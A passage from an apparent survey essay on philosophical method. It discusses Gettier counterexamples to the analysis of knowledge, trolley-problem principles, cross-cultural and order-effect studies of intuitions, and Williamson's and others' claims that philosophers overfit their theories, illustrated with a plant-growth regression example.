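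Sosa could compare the two pranks to the two gusts of wind and deny that Isabella succeeded through skill. But the archer's skill also partly explains why the arrow hit, since the same gusts would have left a badly aimed arrow off target. If a partial explanation is enough for Morris, it seems it should be enough for the archer too. Sosa needs a reading of "because of" that distinguishes Morris from the archer, and "partial credit" doesn't supply one.

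### Knowledge as basic

Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, proposed to stop looking for an analysis of knowledge. Knowing something requires that it be true and that one believe it, which suggests that adding some further condition would complete the analysis. Williamson calls this inference a fallacy. Everything red is coloured, but nothing can be added to "coloured" to get "red" except a condition that already mentions red, such as "red if coloured". If every concept had an analysis, the analysing would never end. He also asks why people would care so much about knowledge if it were as complicated and arbitrary as the later definitions make it.

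Williamson suggests a different kind of account, in which knowing is the most general attitude that people can have only towards truths. Other such attitudes include seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained. On this account, anyone who sees or remembers that something is so also knows it. In *Knowledge First*, Williamson (2014) then explains other ideas in terms of knowledge. A person's evidence is what they know, and believing is related to knowing as trying is to doing.

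In refusing to define knowledge, Williamson returned to a position that the search for an analysis had displaced. Verhaegh found that many philosophers before 1950 thought knowledge was its own kind of thing and could not be explained in simpler terms. Peter Coffey, for example, wrote in a textbook that it could not properly be defined.

Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew, who debated Williamson in print, think knowledge requires belief for a simpler reason. Being a cat entails being a mammal because cats are a kind of mammal, and knowing entails believing because knowledge is a kind of belief. This weakens the case for explaining belief in terms of knowledge, but it doesn't show that knowledge has an analysis, since red is a kind of colour and Williamson's point about red still holds. They also object that knowledge could be impossible to analyse without being the right place to start, and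 that justification might matter more. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, agrees that the lack of an analysis does not by itself make knowledge primary, because most concepts lack one. He argues for starting with knowledge because of how much else it helps to explain.

Williamson also cites the long series of counterexamples, which he says his view would lead one to expect. Dougherty and Rysiew reply that a few decades is not very long, and that some philosophers, including Richard Feldman, think they have solved the problem. Zagzebski's argument weakens this evidence further, because if many of the failed analyses belonged to a family that could not succeed, their failure is little evidence about analyses outside it. Causal theories and safety theories were outside that family and also had problems, but that is a shorter record of failure.

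Williamson's positive account, which treats seeing that something is so as a way of knowing it, can also face counterexamples. Suppose you are looking at rain but have good evidence that you are hallucinating. Some philosophers say that you see that it is raining but do not know it. Williamson answers that you see a situation in which it is raining, but do not see *that* it is raining, because you don't know that this is what you are seeing. He may be right, but if we have to decide whether people know something before we can say whether they see it, cases like this cannot test his claim that seeing is a way of knowing.

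### How much the recipe rules out

The recipe rules out, as past failures alone could not, any amendment that still defines knowledge as true belief plus a condition that can stay fixed while luck changes a false belief into a true one. Adding another clause of the same sort only makes W longer. Cases such as Mary's and Dr Jones's are old errors that the added clauses fail to remove.

The argument leaves open the possibility that amendments make counterexamples rarer. Suppose one in a thousand beliefs that meet W is false through bad luck, and in one in a hundred such cases a second piece of luck would make the belief true. Then about one in 100,000 beliefs that meet W would be a Gettier case of this kind. A stricter W that cut the first figure to one in ten thousand would reduce the total to about one in a million. Each analysis would still be false, but the series could be converging on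 a true one. Williamson recalls that even as a student he did not feel that successive analyses were getting closer to a true one, but the recipe neither supports nor contradicts this impression of the history.

The book chapter *Epistemic Fallibilism* argues more broadly that every attempt to protect the definition from Gettier cases must fail, because even the strongest inductive evidence can't guarantee truth. This would follow if a theorist could add only conditions on the strength of the evidence. But a causal condition, or a requirement that the belief be true because of the believer's skill, concerns how the belief is connected to the fact, so refuting it requires separate counterexamples.

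Zagzebski's argument does not carry over directly to principles about harm. It depends on truth being a separate component of knowledge, which a storyteller can change without changing W. The idea of a permissible act has no obvious counterpart to truth. Bennett's terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to look dead, suggests a more limited procedure. One starts with a principle that forbids intending a certain harm as a means, then describes an agent whose plan requires only something short of that harm, although the harm will happen anyway. The principle does not forbid this act, but most people still judge it wrong.

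A similar move worked against Quinn, when Fischer, Ravizza and Copp described a bomber who relied on an optical illusion instead of involving the civilians. But the move is not guaranteed to work every time. The critic has to find a substitute that would serve the agent's plan, and the act has to seem just as wrong after the change. The move also doesn't work against a principle such as Kamm's Doctrine of Productive Purity, which does not depend on what anyone intends.

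## Accepting an unwelcome verdict or adding a clause, from 2003

"Save the greater number" is about as simple as a moral principle can be. The best-known counterexample to it is Transplant, because it implies that the surgeon may kill the healthy young man for his organs. A theorist faced with this clash can reject the verdict, add a clause to the principle, limit the range of cases it covers, or give it up. (Imre Lakatos had names for several such moves in mathematics.)

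Someone who rejects the verdict holds that the surgeon may operate. The principle stays as simple as before, but the theorist also has to accept similar results in other cases, such as that a judge may frame an innocent man. Utilitarians can soften this by pointing out that people would avoid hospitals if surgeons did such things. But a critic can stipulate that nobody will find out, and most people still think the surgeon may not operate.

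The theorist could instead add a clause, such as "unless this requires killing someone". That gives the accepted verdict on Transplant, but it also forbids the bystander from turning the trolley in Switch. Narrowing the clause to killing someone as a means makes the principle longer still, and the next problem is then Loop.

The theorist could limit the principle to choices about whom to rescue, as when Foot's doctor has a scarce drug to allocate. An added clause would forbid the surgeon to operate, whereas the limited principle doesn't cover his case. It therefore can't be wrong about him, but it gives no guidance to anyone who can save people only by harming someone else. The theorist also needs a reason for the limit other than that it excludes the counterexamples.

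Finally, the theorist could give the principle up. Replacing it with another, such as Foot's, means taking on that principle's counterexamples. The theorist could instead do without principles, as some of the philosophers called particularists do. *Biting Bullets*, an online essay about Timothy Williamson's recent work, contrasts particularists with philosophers who accept unwelcome verdicts for the sake of a simple theory. Particularists never have to accept such verdicts, but they can't use a general principle to explain why the doctor should give the drug to the five while the surgeon may not operate, or to work out what to say about a new case.

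The essay gives an example of how much explanation a theorist can lose by accommodating every verdict. A standard model represents a person's beliefs by the set of possibilities she has not ruled out. Suppose you tell her a die has landed on a prime number. Only 2, 3 and 5 remain in the set, so the model implies that she believes the die did not land on 4, even if she has no idea which numbers are prime. To avoid this result, a theorist can add a possibility in which 4 is prime. But then the model no longer predicts how the news will affect her bets, and the theorist has to stipulate each answer.

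### Weatherson's defence of justified true belief

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, pointed out that how philosophers treat counterexamples depends on the field. In ethics, they consider it a weakness of utilitarianism that it sometimes recommends punishing an innocent person, but few think this refutes the theory outright. In the theory of knowledge, they thought Gettier's cases immediately refuted the view that knowledge is justified true belief. According to Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, David Lewis listed only two people who may have conclusively refuted a philosophical theory, Gettier and the logician Kurt Gödel. Weatherson thought that the theorists of knowledge, rather than the ethicists, were usually mistaken.

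He accepted that Smith *seems* not to know, but denied that this settles whether he does. We can't keep everything that seems true about knowledge anyway. Many people would agree that

- people with the same evidence know the same things,
- we know many things about the world around us,
- some victims of massive deception have the same evidence as we do, but few true beliefs about their surroundings, and
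- people can know only what is true.

These statements can't all be true. If the first three are true, the victims know as much about their surroundings as we do about ours, which requires them to have many true beliefs.

Weatherson also gave an example in which rejecting a verdict seems right. Gilbert Ryle thought that a morally neutral act, such as scratching your head, is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Calling it voluntary does sound odd. Paul Grice explained that people don't usually call an act voluntary unless they have some reason to raise the question, so the remark would sound odd even if it were true. Grice's theory could therefore count head-scratching as voluntary, and it was simpler than Ryle's.

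Weatherson proposed to judge a theory by how few verdicts it contradicts, whether its general consequences are acceptable, whether it connects the concept with other important ones, and how simple it is. A verdict counts for less if it is weak, if it concerns a fantastic case, or if someone can explain its error. He thought justified true belief did badly on verdicts but seemed to do better than its rivals on the other three criteria. He did not think simplicity could outweigh everything else. "A person knows *p* if and only if the person exists and *p* is true" is very simple, but it contradicts far too many verdicts.

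Weatherson used a theory of Lewis's to explain why simplicity should affect what a word means. In this theory, some properties are more natural than others, roughly because the things that have them resemble each other in important ways. A word refers to the property that best combines naturalness with a good fit to how people use the word. For example, people used to call whales fish. If use alone determined meaning, their word "fish" would have covered whales and they would have been right. It is more sensible to say they were wrong, because whales don't belong to the natural group that contains most of the animals they called fish. In the same way, people who say Smith doesn't know may be wrong about what "know" refers to.

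One objection is that anyone who starts saying that Smith knows has changed the meaning of "know". Weatherson replied that a change in use changes the meaning only if it makes a different natural property the best match. He took the repeated failure of analyses as evidence that no reasonably natural property lies close to our use of the word. Justified true belief could then be the best match even though it fits that use poorly. But analyses would also keep failing if knowledge were a natural property that has no analysis, as Williamson believes.

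Weatherson claimed only that the old analysis possibly, though perhaps not probably, deserved to survive, and he ended with an argument against it that he found compelling. Peter Klein had suggested to him that there are two ways to have a justified true belief. The belief may be justified partly because it is true, or it may be both justified and true by coincidence. If the two have little in common, "justified true belief" is like "jade", which covers two different minerals, and the analysis loses its main advantage, its naturalness. Gettier's cases would then reveal a fault that people could recognise without trusting the verdict on Smith. Weatherson thought that few of the later counterexamples in Shope's survey could be used against their targets in this way.

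### Williamson's four demands

If nearly everyone is wrong about Smith, we need to know how that happened. They may be relying on a heuristic, a rule of thumb for solving some kind of problem. In *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) gives the example of sniffing food to check whether it is safe to eat. A heuristic is quick and usually right, and people may not notice that they are using one. If they all use the same one, they may all make the same mistake.

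Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, says that a convincing defence of justified true belief along these lines would have to

1. say which heuristic is responsible,
2. give independent evidence that people use it,
3. show how it leads them to judge that Smith does not know, and
4. explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief, and not to something closer to the heuristic that Smith lacks.

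His own "persistence heuristic" illustrates what the first three involve. In one story, Mary is in London when a man wolf-whistles at her. She takes a step towards him and slaps him. If someone asks where she slapped him, you will say London, although the story doesn't rule out that her step took her out of the city. We assume that small changes don't matter, and we could hardly do otherwise, because nobody can keep rechecking everything. The same assumption makes it seem that losing one hair can never make a person bald, which would imply that nobody could go bald one hair at a time.

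Suppose someone defends justified true belief with the heuristic "if people are right by luck, say that they don't know". This would produce the verdict that Smith doesn't know. But people say that a man who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle knows what he reads in it. The defender could add an exception for luck in getting the evidence, but Williamson warns against refining heuristics this way, because a rule with exceptions takes longer to apply and people are less likely to be using it. Even if the simple rule survived, the defender would have to explain why "know", which people refuse to apply to beliefs that are true by luck, doesn't refer to something those beliefs lack.

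Williamson knows of no promising attempt to meet any of the four demands. That is a little unfair to Weatherson, whose appeal to natural properties addresses the last one. But the appeal works only if justified true belief is a natural property, and Williamson gives reasons to doubt that it is. We explain what animals and small children do by what they know, such as where things are, and whether they are justified seems irrelevant.

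His other reason comes from a simple formal model in which anyone justified in believing *b* is also justified in believing "*a* or *b*", whatever *a* is. If *t* is true and *b* is a justified belief, even a false one, then "*t* or *b*" is true because *t* is, and justified because *b* is, so the analysis counts it as knowledge. Conversely, any justified true belief *p* is equivalent to "*p* or *p*", which also joins a truth to a justified belief. In the model, then, the analysis counts as knowledge exactly what can be formed by joining a truth to a justified belief with "or". "Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona" has the same form as everything else it counts as knowledge. Real people don't form all these beliefs, as Williamson acknowledges, but the model supports Klein's suspicion that the analysis puts unrelated things together.

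*Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* considers Weatherson's defence and another by Stephen Hetherington, adds a third, and still concludes that knowledge is not justified true belief.

### Thomson and the bystander

In ethics, Thomson gave up her famous verdict that a bystander may turn the trolley. Mahon (2021), in *Murderer At The Switch*, recounts that one of her graduate students, Alex Friedman, examined the proposed solutions to the trolley problem, including hers, and found that none worked. He concluded that the bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley. Thomson agreed in her 2008 paper "Turning the Trolley". She had first used a verdict of this kind against Foot in 1976, in the case of Frank the passenger, and many later principles had been designed to fit it.

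Her argument lets the bystander in Switch also turn the trolley onto a track where he is standing. Thomson thought it would be outrageous for him to turn it onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself. But morality doesn't require him to give up his life, so he may let the five die. In the original case, he can't turn the trolley onto himself. If he wouldn't have done so anyway, Thomson argued, he can't decently force on someone else a sacrifice he would refuse to make. If he would have turned it onto himself, the workman still hasn't agreed to die. Either way, she concluded, he must not turn the trolley.

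The driver must still turn the trolley, because he will kill the five if he doesn't. Foot's principle gives both of these verdicts and also forbids pushing the heavy man off the footbridge. Philosophers no longer need to explain why a bystander may turn a trolley but not push a man, so Thomson called the trolley problem a "nonproblem".

Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, replies that whether a person can decently do something is a different question from whether it is permissible. If you would refuse to let your own toenail be blackened to save five lives, you can't decently blacken someone else's to save them. But you should still do it, because five lives matter more. Your refusal reflects badly on your character but doesn't affect whether the five should live. Shaver adds that people who thought the bystander may turn the trolley always knew that the workman hadn't agreed to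 die.

Kamm objects that Thomson's reasoning would forbid too much. You may keep a life preserver that you need, even if five people will drown without it. If you don't need it, you may throw it to the five instead of to one other person, even though he will drown against his will. You then impose on him a loss that you would not accept yourself. Thomson could reply that you are only letting him die. But then the objection to turning the trolley comes from the difference between killing and letting die, and the bystander's unwillingness to sacrifice himself adds nothing to it.

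Thomson's case now rests only on the appeal of Foot's distinction and the failure of the alternatives. That failure is some evidence that no good principle separates Switch from Footbridge, although philosophers may just not have found one.

Foot's principle also still has counterexamples even if the verdict on Switch is rejected. Kamm describes a driver who can avoid running over the five only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man from a bridge into the trolley's path. He has to kill either five people or one, so under Foot's principle he should press the button. Kamm thinks pressing it is as wrong as operating in Transplant. The amendment Thomson once considered for the surgeon who had poisoned his patients doesn't help, because the driver would be killing the five here and now. To deal with this old fault, Thomson would have to reject another verdict or add a clause.

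### Unger and Fried

Peter Unger had already rejected far more verdicts in his 1996 book *Living High and Letting Die*. Unlike Thomson, who came to forbid something that most people permit, he mostly permitted things that they forbid. As Weatherson describes it, Unger argues that people judge otherwise similar cases differently when the suffering is more conspicuous in one, and that we should stop trusting these verdicts because conspicuousness makes no moral difference.

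Unger also had an explanation for cases like the man asleep in his hammock. People see the man as having no part in the problem of those in the trolley's path, and Unger thought that seeing people as separate in this way distorts moral judgement. But if the man in the hammock is no different from the workman on the side track, it could be wrong to kill either. Unger assumed that the bystander may turn the trolley. Someone who follows Thomson can accept Unger's explanation, deny that the bystander may turn the trolley, and still hold that it is wrong to kill the man in the hammock.

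In *What does matter?*, a review essay on Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*, Fried (2012) argues that philosophers should leave trolley problems behind. Outside crime, nearly all the harm people do to others comes from useful activities that put unidentified people at some risk. A delivery company, for example, may be able to predict roughly how many people its vans will kill over ten years, but not which people. The company can't use Foot's principle to decide how fast the vans may go, because at almost any useful speed they will eventually kill someone. Fried concludes that principles of this sort will be of marginal use at best if they can't deal with risk.

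This is a serious objection to treating trolley verdicts as the main evidence for a theory of harm, but it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Anyone who sets a speed limit for the vans still has to decide when a benefit to many people justifies harm to a few.

### Choosing what to give up

A verdict that many people hold firmly is harder to reject. The verdict on the surgeon is about as firm as any in ethics. The verdict on the bystander is popular but may be less firm. In *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, Di Nucci found that 67 per cent of people would throw the switch if asked about it first, but only 39 per cent if they had just considered sacrificing themselves. Even a firm and popular verdict can be wrong. Weatherson notes that slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years.

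It therefore helps to explain how people came to make the mistake. Thomson recognised that she needed such an explanation, and wrote that we need to ask why so many people think it obvious that the bystander may turn the trolley. But an explanation of a verdict counts against it only if people would have reached the same verdict whether or not it was true. We can explain why people believe that fire is hot, but that doesn't count against the belief, because they believe it as a result of fire being hot. Grice's account of "voluntary" passes this test, because calling a head-scratch voluntary would sound odd whether or not it was voluntary.

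Adding a clause is easier to justify if the clause explains more than the example that prompted it, as Thomson's distinction in the violinist case does. A clause that exempts surgeons from having to save the greater number explains nothing beyond the surgeon example. Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties covers many cases, but it may not explain them. Mahon quotes Thomson as admitting in 2008 that she knew of no thoroughly convincing account of why negative duties outweigh positive ones.

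One could also compare the harm done by acting on a wrong answer. If Smith does know that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, little harm comes from saying that he doesn't. A surgeon who wrongly accepts "save the greater number" may kill an innocent man, but if the principle is right, a surgeon who rejects it lets five people die when only one had to. To compare these harms, we would already need to know whether killing is worse than letting die, which is the point in dispute. In a real hospital the comparison is easier, because both sides can agree that more patients will die if the sick are afraid to see a surgeon.

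## Unreliable verdicts and overfitted theories, from 2001

A verdict's weight against a principle should depend partly on who shares the verdict. For decades, philosophers mostly relied on their own verdicts and those of their colleagues. In 2001 three philosophers published a test of whether other people agreed.

### Gettier cases in other countries

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, gave students at an American university short stories and asked whether the person in each one "really knows" something or "only believes" it. In one story, Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for many years. He doesn't know that a thief recently took the Buick, or that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About three-quarters of the 66 students with Western backgrounds said Bob only believes it. But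 57 per cent of the 23 students with East Asian backgrounds said he really knows, as did 61 per cent of the 23 whose families came from the Indian subcontinent.

Weinberg and his colleagues wrote that most of the world's population apparently did not share philosophers' verdict on Gettier's cases. If so, Gettier had perhaps discovered something about Western habits of speech rather than about knowledge. The blog post *Talking about knowing* mentions an awkward example for this view, Narayan Champawat, who joined the search for Gettier cases as early as 1964.

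The result also came from very small groups. If two of the 23 East Asian students had answered differently, most of that group would have agreed with the Western students. Other researchers repeated the test and did not find the difference, including in one project with four separate samples. Weinberg has since accepted that the finding was wrong.

In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues gave people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan two new stories, one about a hospital patient and one about a colleague's holiday. According to Weinberg, well under half of the participants in each country said that the person in either story knew. Machery and Stich's team later tested people at 24 sites in 23 countries and again found that the philosophers' verdict, that the person does not know, was widespread.

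A still larger project gave three stories to 4,724 people in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to credit someone with knowledge in an ordinary case of justified true belief than in a Gettier case. Philosophers expected a difference in this direction, but its size varied from story to story.

Details that should not matter to knowledge also affect the verdict. In the studies Weinberg surveys, people were less inclined to deny knowledge in a Gettier case if they had just read about someone whose justified belief was false. They were more inclined to deny it when the belief came from another person's word than when it came from a stopped clock. When a person's pen had been swapped for a nearly identical one, many people said that the owner still knew the pen was there, but few said that Smith knew that Jones owned a Ford or Brown was in Barcelona. In a memory test, participants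 read a story with the structure of a Gettier case, in which a detective "thought" a suspect was guilty. Nearly half later remembered the word as "knew".

The fake-barn verdict is less well supported. Weinberg reports very little evidence that people generally deny that someone in Henry's position knows he is seeing a barn. That weakens the case for conditions that philosophers added or kept to exclude Henry's belief from knowledge, such as Pritchard's safety requirement.

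Researchers still disagree about how much philosophical verdicts vary between groups of people. Joshua Knobe has argued that they vary surprisingly little. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Machery and Stich reply that Knobe relied on a selective sample of studies, and that a wider sample shows significant variation. But the evidence that verdicts on Gettier cases differ between cultures is now weak.

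### Trolley cases in a different order

In a BBC poll of about 14,000 people, which Otsuka cites, about 77 per cent said that one *should* turn the trolley in Switch. That figure is lower than the one from Marc Hauser's online test, but the two are compatible, because saying that one should turn the trolley is a stronger claim than saying that one may. The almost even split over Loop in Hauser's test is more of a problem, because philosophers have rejected whole principles based on that case.

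In 2012 Liao and three colleagues reported that the verdict on Loop also depends on what people have just read. Participants who had first considered Switch were more willing to permit turning the trolley in Loop than those who had first considered pushing a man off a footbridge. Thomson's 1985 paper presents Loop after Switch and several pages before the footbridge, so her readers met the cases in the order that favours her verdict.

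In another study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether trained philosophers give steadier verdicts. More than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy judged moral cases in varying orders, as did larger groups of other academics and non-academics. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse, including double effect. In a second study, in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and think about other versions of the case before answering, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no less affected by order than the rest.

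These results are a problem for reflective equilibrium. If the order of two stories can change people's judgements and principles, two equally careful people may end up with different principles because they read the stories in different orders.

### Six measurements of a plant

Statisticians have long had to build theories from data that contain errors, and they have found that a theory can fit such data too well. Suppose a plant grows exactly 10 millimetres a week, but nobody knows this, and each measurement of its height may be off by a millimetre.

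| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True height (mm) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Measured height (mm) | 11 | 19 | 30 | 41 | 49 | 60 |

One way to predict the height in week 7 is to find the straight line closest to the six measurements. Least squares, the usual method, gives height = 0.4 + 9.886 × week. This line misses every measurement, by up to 1.2 mm, and predicts 69.6 mm for week 7, when the true height will be 70 mm.

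Another way is to use a fifth-degree polynomial, an equation with terms up to the fifth power of the week number. It has six adjustable coefficients, so one can always make the curve pass exactly through six data points. The resulting curve predicts a height of 98 mm in week 7.

The curve goes wrong because it magnifies errors. If the measurements are m₁ to m₆, its prediction for week 7 is

6m₆ − 15m₅ + 20m₄ − 15m₃ + 6m₂ − m₁

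An error of 1 mm in week 4 therefore changes the prediction by 20 mm, whereas with the straight line, an error of 1 mm in any week changes it by less than 1 mm.

New data do not solve the problem if the theorist insists on a perfect fit. Suppose the plant measures 71 mm in week 7. The line hardly changes and now predicts 80.3 mm for week 8. A sixth-degree polynomial can pass through all seven measurements, but it predicts 25 mm, which would mean the plant loses about two-thirds of its height in a week.

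A perfect fit also hides mistakes. Suppose someone had misread 41 mm as 51 mm in week 4. The best straight line through the first six measurements would pass more than 9 mm below the misread value and within 3 mm of the other five, so the mistake would stand out. The fifth-degree curve would pass through the misread value and predict 298 mm for week 7.

This fault is called overfitting, and a model's adjustable coefficients are its degrees of freedom. A standard safeguard is to fit the model to some of the data and test it on the rest, which is called the held-out data.

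### Williamson on the analysis of knowledge

In his 2024 book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson argues that philosophers overfitted their analyses of knowledge, causation and freedom. They have collected scores of thought experiments about knowledge and expect a theory to agree with the standard verdict on each. Even if each verdict is probably right, it is unlikely that all of them are. If 60 independent verdicts each have a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 5 per cent.

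On Williamson's account, adding a conjunct or disjunct to an analysis is like adding a term to the equation for the plant. Philosophers did not count these additions against an analysis and, as a statistician would expect, ended up with unstable theories that failed on new cases. He sees no sign that the series of analyses was converging.

He also doubts that the longer analyses could describe the concept people actually use. Working out whether such an analysis applies to a story is slow and difficult, like applying a complicated law, but people use the word "know" effortlessly in ordinary conversation. Some philosophers now say that they are analysing knowledge itself, not anyone's concept of it. That would explain why people don't need the analysis to use the word, but it doesn't help with the counterexamples, since nearly all of them count against both kinds of analysis.

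In the plant example, the straight line predicted week 7 better than the complicated curve did. If the later analyses are overfitted, justified true belief should likewise do better than they do on new cases. It sometimes does. It gives the accepted verdicts on Mrs Grabit's story, which is a counterexample to the simple no-defeater condition, and on the rubbish chute, which is a counterexample to sensitivity. If Bogardus is right about the atomic clock, it also does better there than safety. But it wrongly implies that the man with the broken thermometer knows the temperature, and it fails in all the cases modelled on Gettier's. These cases are not a fair sample, because critics designed most of them to challenge a particular theory.

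In the plant example, a theorist who insists on the curve misses a simple and correct answer. Williamson conjectures that philosophers missed no such answer, because there was no correct analysis to find, and this makes the comparison less close. If he is right, and the verdicts on Gettier's cases are also right, as he believes, then the theorists failed mainly because they were fitting the wrong kind of equation to mostly accurate data. Accepting a looser fit helps when the data are inaccurate, but it would not have produced a correct analysis if none existed.

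Weinberg draws a different lesson, that "more noise means simpler curves". He thinks the verdicts on Gettier cases are noisy enough that knowledge could be justified true belief after all, though he does not claim that it is. He adds that Gettier cases are rare and depend on details people seldom know about each other, such as exactly how someone reasoned their way to a belief. On his view, these cases may be outliers that should have little influence on the theory.

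The difficulty is that the plant's measurements were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, whereas verdicts on Gettier cases mostly lean the same way. Weinberg grants this. The surveys show that the verdict varies in strength, but a majority rarely says that the person knows. A theory that contradicts nearly all of these majorities is not just smoothing out random errors.

Defenders of the simpler theory could say that the error is systematic because everyone relies on the same faulty rule of thumb. Williamson compares such errors to a repeatable experiment with a hidden design flaw. But simplicity alone won't always reveal the flaw. If a worn ruler adds 5 mm to every reading, a straight line will fit the wrong heights as well as the right ones. To show that a rule of thumb misleads people about Smith, someone would have to identify the rule, which is the first of Williamson's four demands.

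### Powers on trolley principles

Powers (2025), in *Moral Overfitting*, makes a similar complaint about ethics. Powers distinguishes moral laws, which have no exceptions, from moral models, which predict from a description of a case whether an act in it is right or wrong. A model can be useful without being perfectly true. Biologists have a good model of the cell membrane, for example, although they may never find exceptionless laws of biology. But a model needs to predict well, so its builders must worry about overfitting.

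Powers's main example is Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but also accepted the husband's superiority to the wife. Most people around Kant thought unequal marriage was acceptable. A theorist could fit that verdict by adding a clause about husbands to the general principle, but the amended principle would also permit other kinds of inequality between men and women. Powers suggests that Kant could have become suspicious of the clause even without seeing that the verdict was wrong, because it made a simple and general principle complicated and specific.

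That is a reason to suspect a clause, but hardly enough to reject it. An exception for self-defence also makes "do not kill" more complicated and specific, and most people think it improves the rule. Powers acknowledges that overfitting is only one sign of a bad model and that some additions are justified.

The trolley literature looks especially vulnerable to overfitting. When a principle gives the wrong result in a new case, philosophers revise or replace it, and they have no agreed way to tell whether the new version is overfitted. The index of a 2022 book by Kamm lists 25 cases under the trolley problem, many with variations. Powers claims only that it would be optimistic to suppose that none of the clauses is a mistake, and does not claim to have shown that any particular one is.

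Powers also admits that the usual safeguards don't transfer easily to ethics. It isn't obvious which moral verdicts to hold out for testing, or whether there are enough good ones to spare any. Checking whether several models agree won't help either, because they agree about promise-breaking but disagree about harming one person to save many, which is where we need help. A forecaster who predicted clouds can look at the sky, but nobody can check in the same way whether it was right to turn a trolley.

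Surveys might be a partial substitute. After one philosopher publishes a principle, another could write new cases and ask people who have never heard of the principle for their verdicts. This would test whether the principle predicts what people say. But Powers wants a model that predicts what is actually right and wrong, so we would also need some reason to trust the new verdicts.

Powers proposes that we should be most ready to revise a model for cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. For example, the rule "One person will come to harm if we save several others" generates both Switch and Footbridge. Powers thinks that Kamm's tractor cases would need a more complicated rule, so if a model gives a bad result there, the mistake may have been to apply it to those cases at all. Powers finds that undergraduates can invent good Gettier cases in five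 minutes, which suggests that these cases share a simple structure. Powers would therefore trust them, whereas Weinberg would give them less weight because they are strange.

The rule may not exclude the tractor cases, since in those too, one person will be harmed if we save several others. Whether a case needs a special rule depends on how much detail we include in its description, and Powers doesn't say how much to include. The advice is also less useful to Kamm, who used one of the tractor cases to show that her own principle was too strong. Powers agrees that someone looking for an exceptionless moral law has to consider such cases.

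### Replies to the charge of overfitting

Some subjects may be complicated. Most plants eventually stop growing, so a straight line will in time describe their growth badly, and a better equation will need another term. In *The maturation of the Gettier problem*, Hazlett (2014) writes that many philosophers now think the difficulty of the problem results from a few simple assumptions, though it is tempting to read that difficulty as a sign of hidden complexity in knowledge.

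Williamson agrees that extra complexity is sometimes justified. Around 1960, Saul Kripke added a parameter for possible worlds to logicians' formal models. This gave the models another degree of freedom, but, as Williamson says in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, the new framework was immediately useful in logic, linguistics and metaphysics, and soon in computer science and economics. Few of the clauses that philosophers have added to the analysis of knowledge have been useful for anything else. Sosa's idea of success through skill is one of the better candidates, because it applies to archery as well as belief.

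Another reply is that nobody can count the degrees of freedom in a philosophical theory. Williamson concedes that any count would involve too many fairly arbitrary choices, and that counting can mislead even in science. For example, a sine wave has three adjustable numbers, for its height, frequency and starting point, while a cubic equation has four. Yet a sine wave with a high enough frequency can pass through or near almost any set of points.

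Some conditions for knowledge are like that sine wave. "The belief is safe" is a short clause, but its loose notions of method and closeness let it fit almost any verdict. A long analysis whose terms all have fixed meanings could be much less flexible. The number of verdicts a theory could have accommodated is therefore a better measure of its flexibility than the number of clauses it has.

It can be hard to tell whether part of a theory is adjustable. The philosopher Kit Fine, defending his own theory about meaning and truth, argues that one of its extra components is not adjustable, because the world fixes it, as it fixes the speed of light. Williamson replies that if we don't know the value of a constant, we can still change our hypotheses about it whenever they don't fit the data. A safety theorist could argue that the world also fixes which cases are close, and would face the same reply.

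A third objection comes from machine learning, where very large models can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this is puzzling only if one expects simpler models to predict better. According to *Biting Bullets*, Williamson answers that philosophers usually want to understand things, not just predict them, and that a model with trillions of parameters gives them little understanding. This answer is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that a complicated theory will fail on the next case with the claim that the theory won't explain much even if it succeeds.

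Daniel Greco, who wrote *Biting Bullets*, also reviewed Williamson's book. (He is not the John Greco who explains knowledge in terms of credit.) In the review, Greco (2025) calls Williamson "a paradigmatic bullet biter". Greco is sympathetic to the method but disagrees with Williamson about how to allow for people's logical mistakes.

The review also compares the book with Williamson's earlier work, in which evidence consists only of what people know and so can't be false. In the book, the verdicts that theories have to fit are "data", and some data are false. Greco finds a difference in emphasis but no inconsistency. But in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025), one reader complained that the distinction between evidence and data plays no real role in science or everyday life. Another thought that it revives scepticism, since a sceptic who can no longer say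 that our evidence is unreliable can say that our data are.

A third reader objected to treating widespread verdicts as errors at all. When one speaker misuses a word, we can correct them by pointing to how competent speakers use it. But if competent speakers all use a word the same way, a theory of its meaning should explain that pattern. This reader was less sure that the point applies outside the study of language. It probably has some force for "know", and the last of Williamson's four demands on defenders of justified true belief reflects a similar worry.

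Another comment is that we may not have to choose between a simple theory and a complicated one. Someone who has studied only Euclid's geometry might doubt his axiom about parallel lines. She could accept the axiom because the system is elegant, or attach exceptions to it. But she could also decline to believe any geometry until someone works out a better one, and mathematicians did eventually develop geometries without that axiom.

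## Two earlier cycles of amendment that ended

Mathematics and AI have both been through long cycles of counterexample and amendment that ended. In the nineteenth century mathematicians kept repairing a formula about solid shapes, and in the 1980s AI researchers kept repairing logics for rules that have exceptions. In each case a new theory eventually dealt with many of the exceptions together, though more completely in mathematics than in AI.

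### Euler's formula

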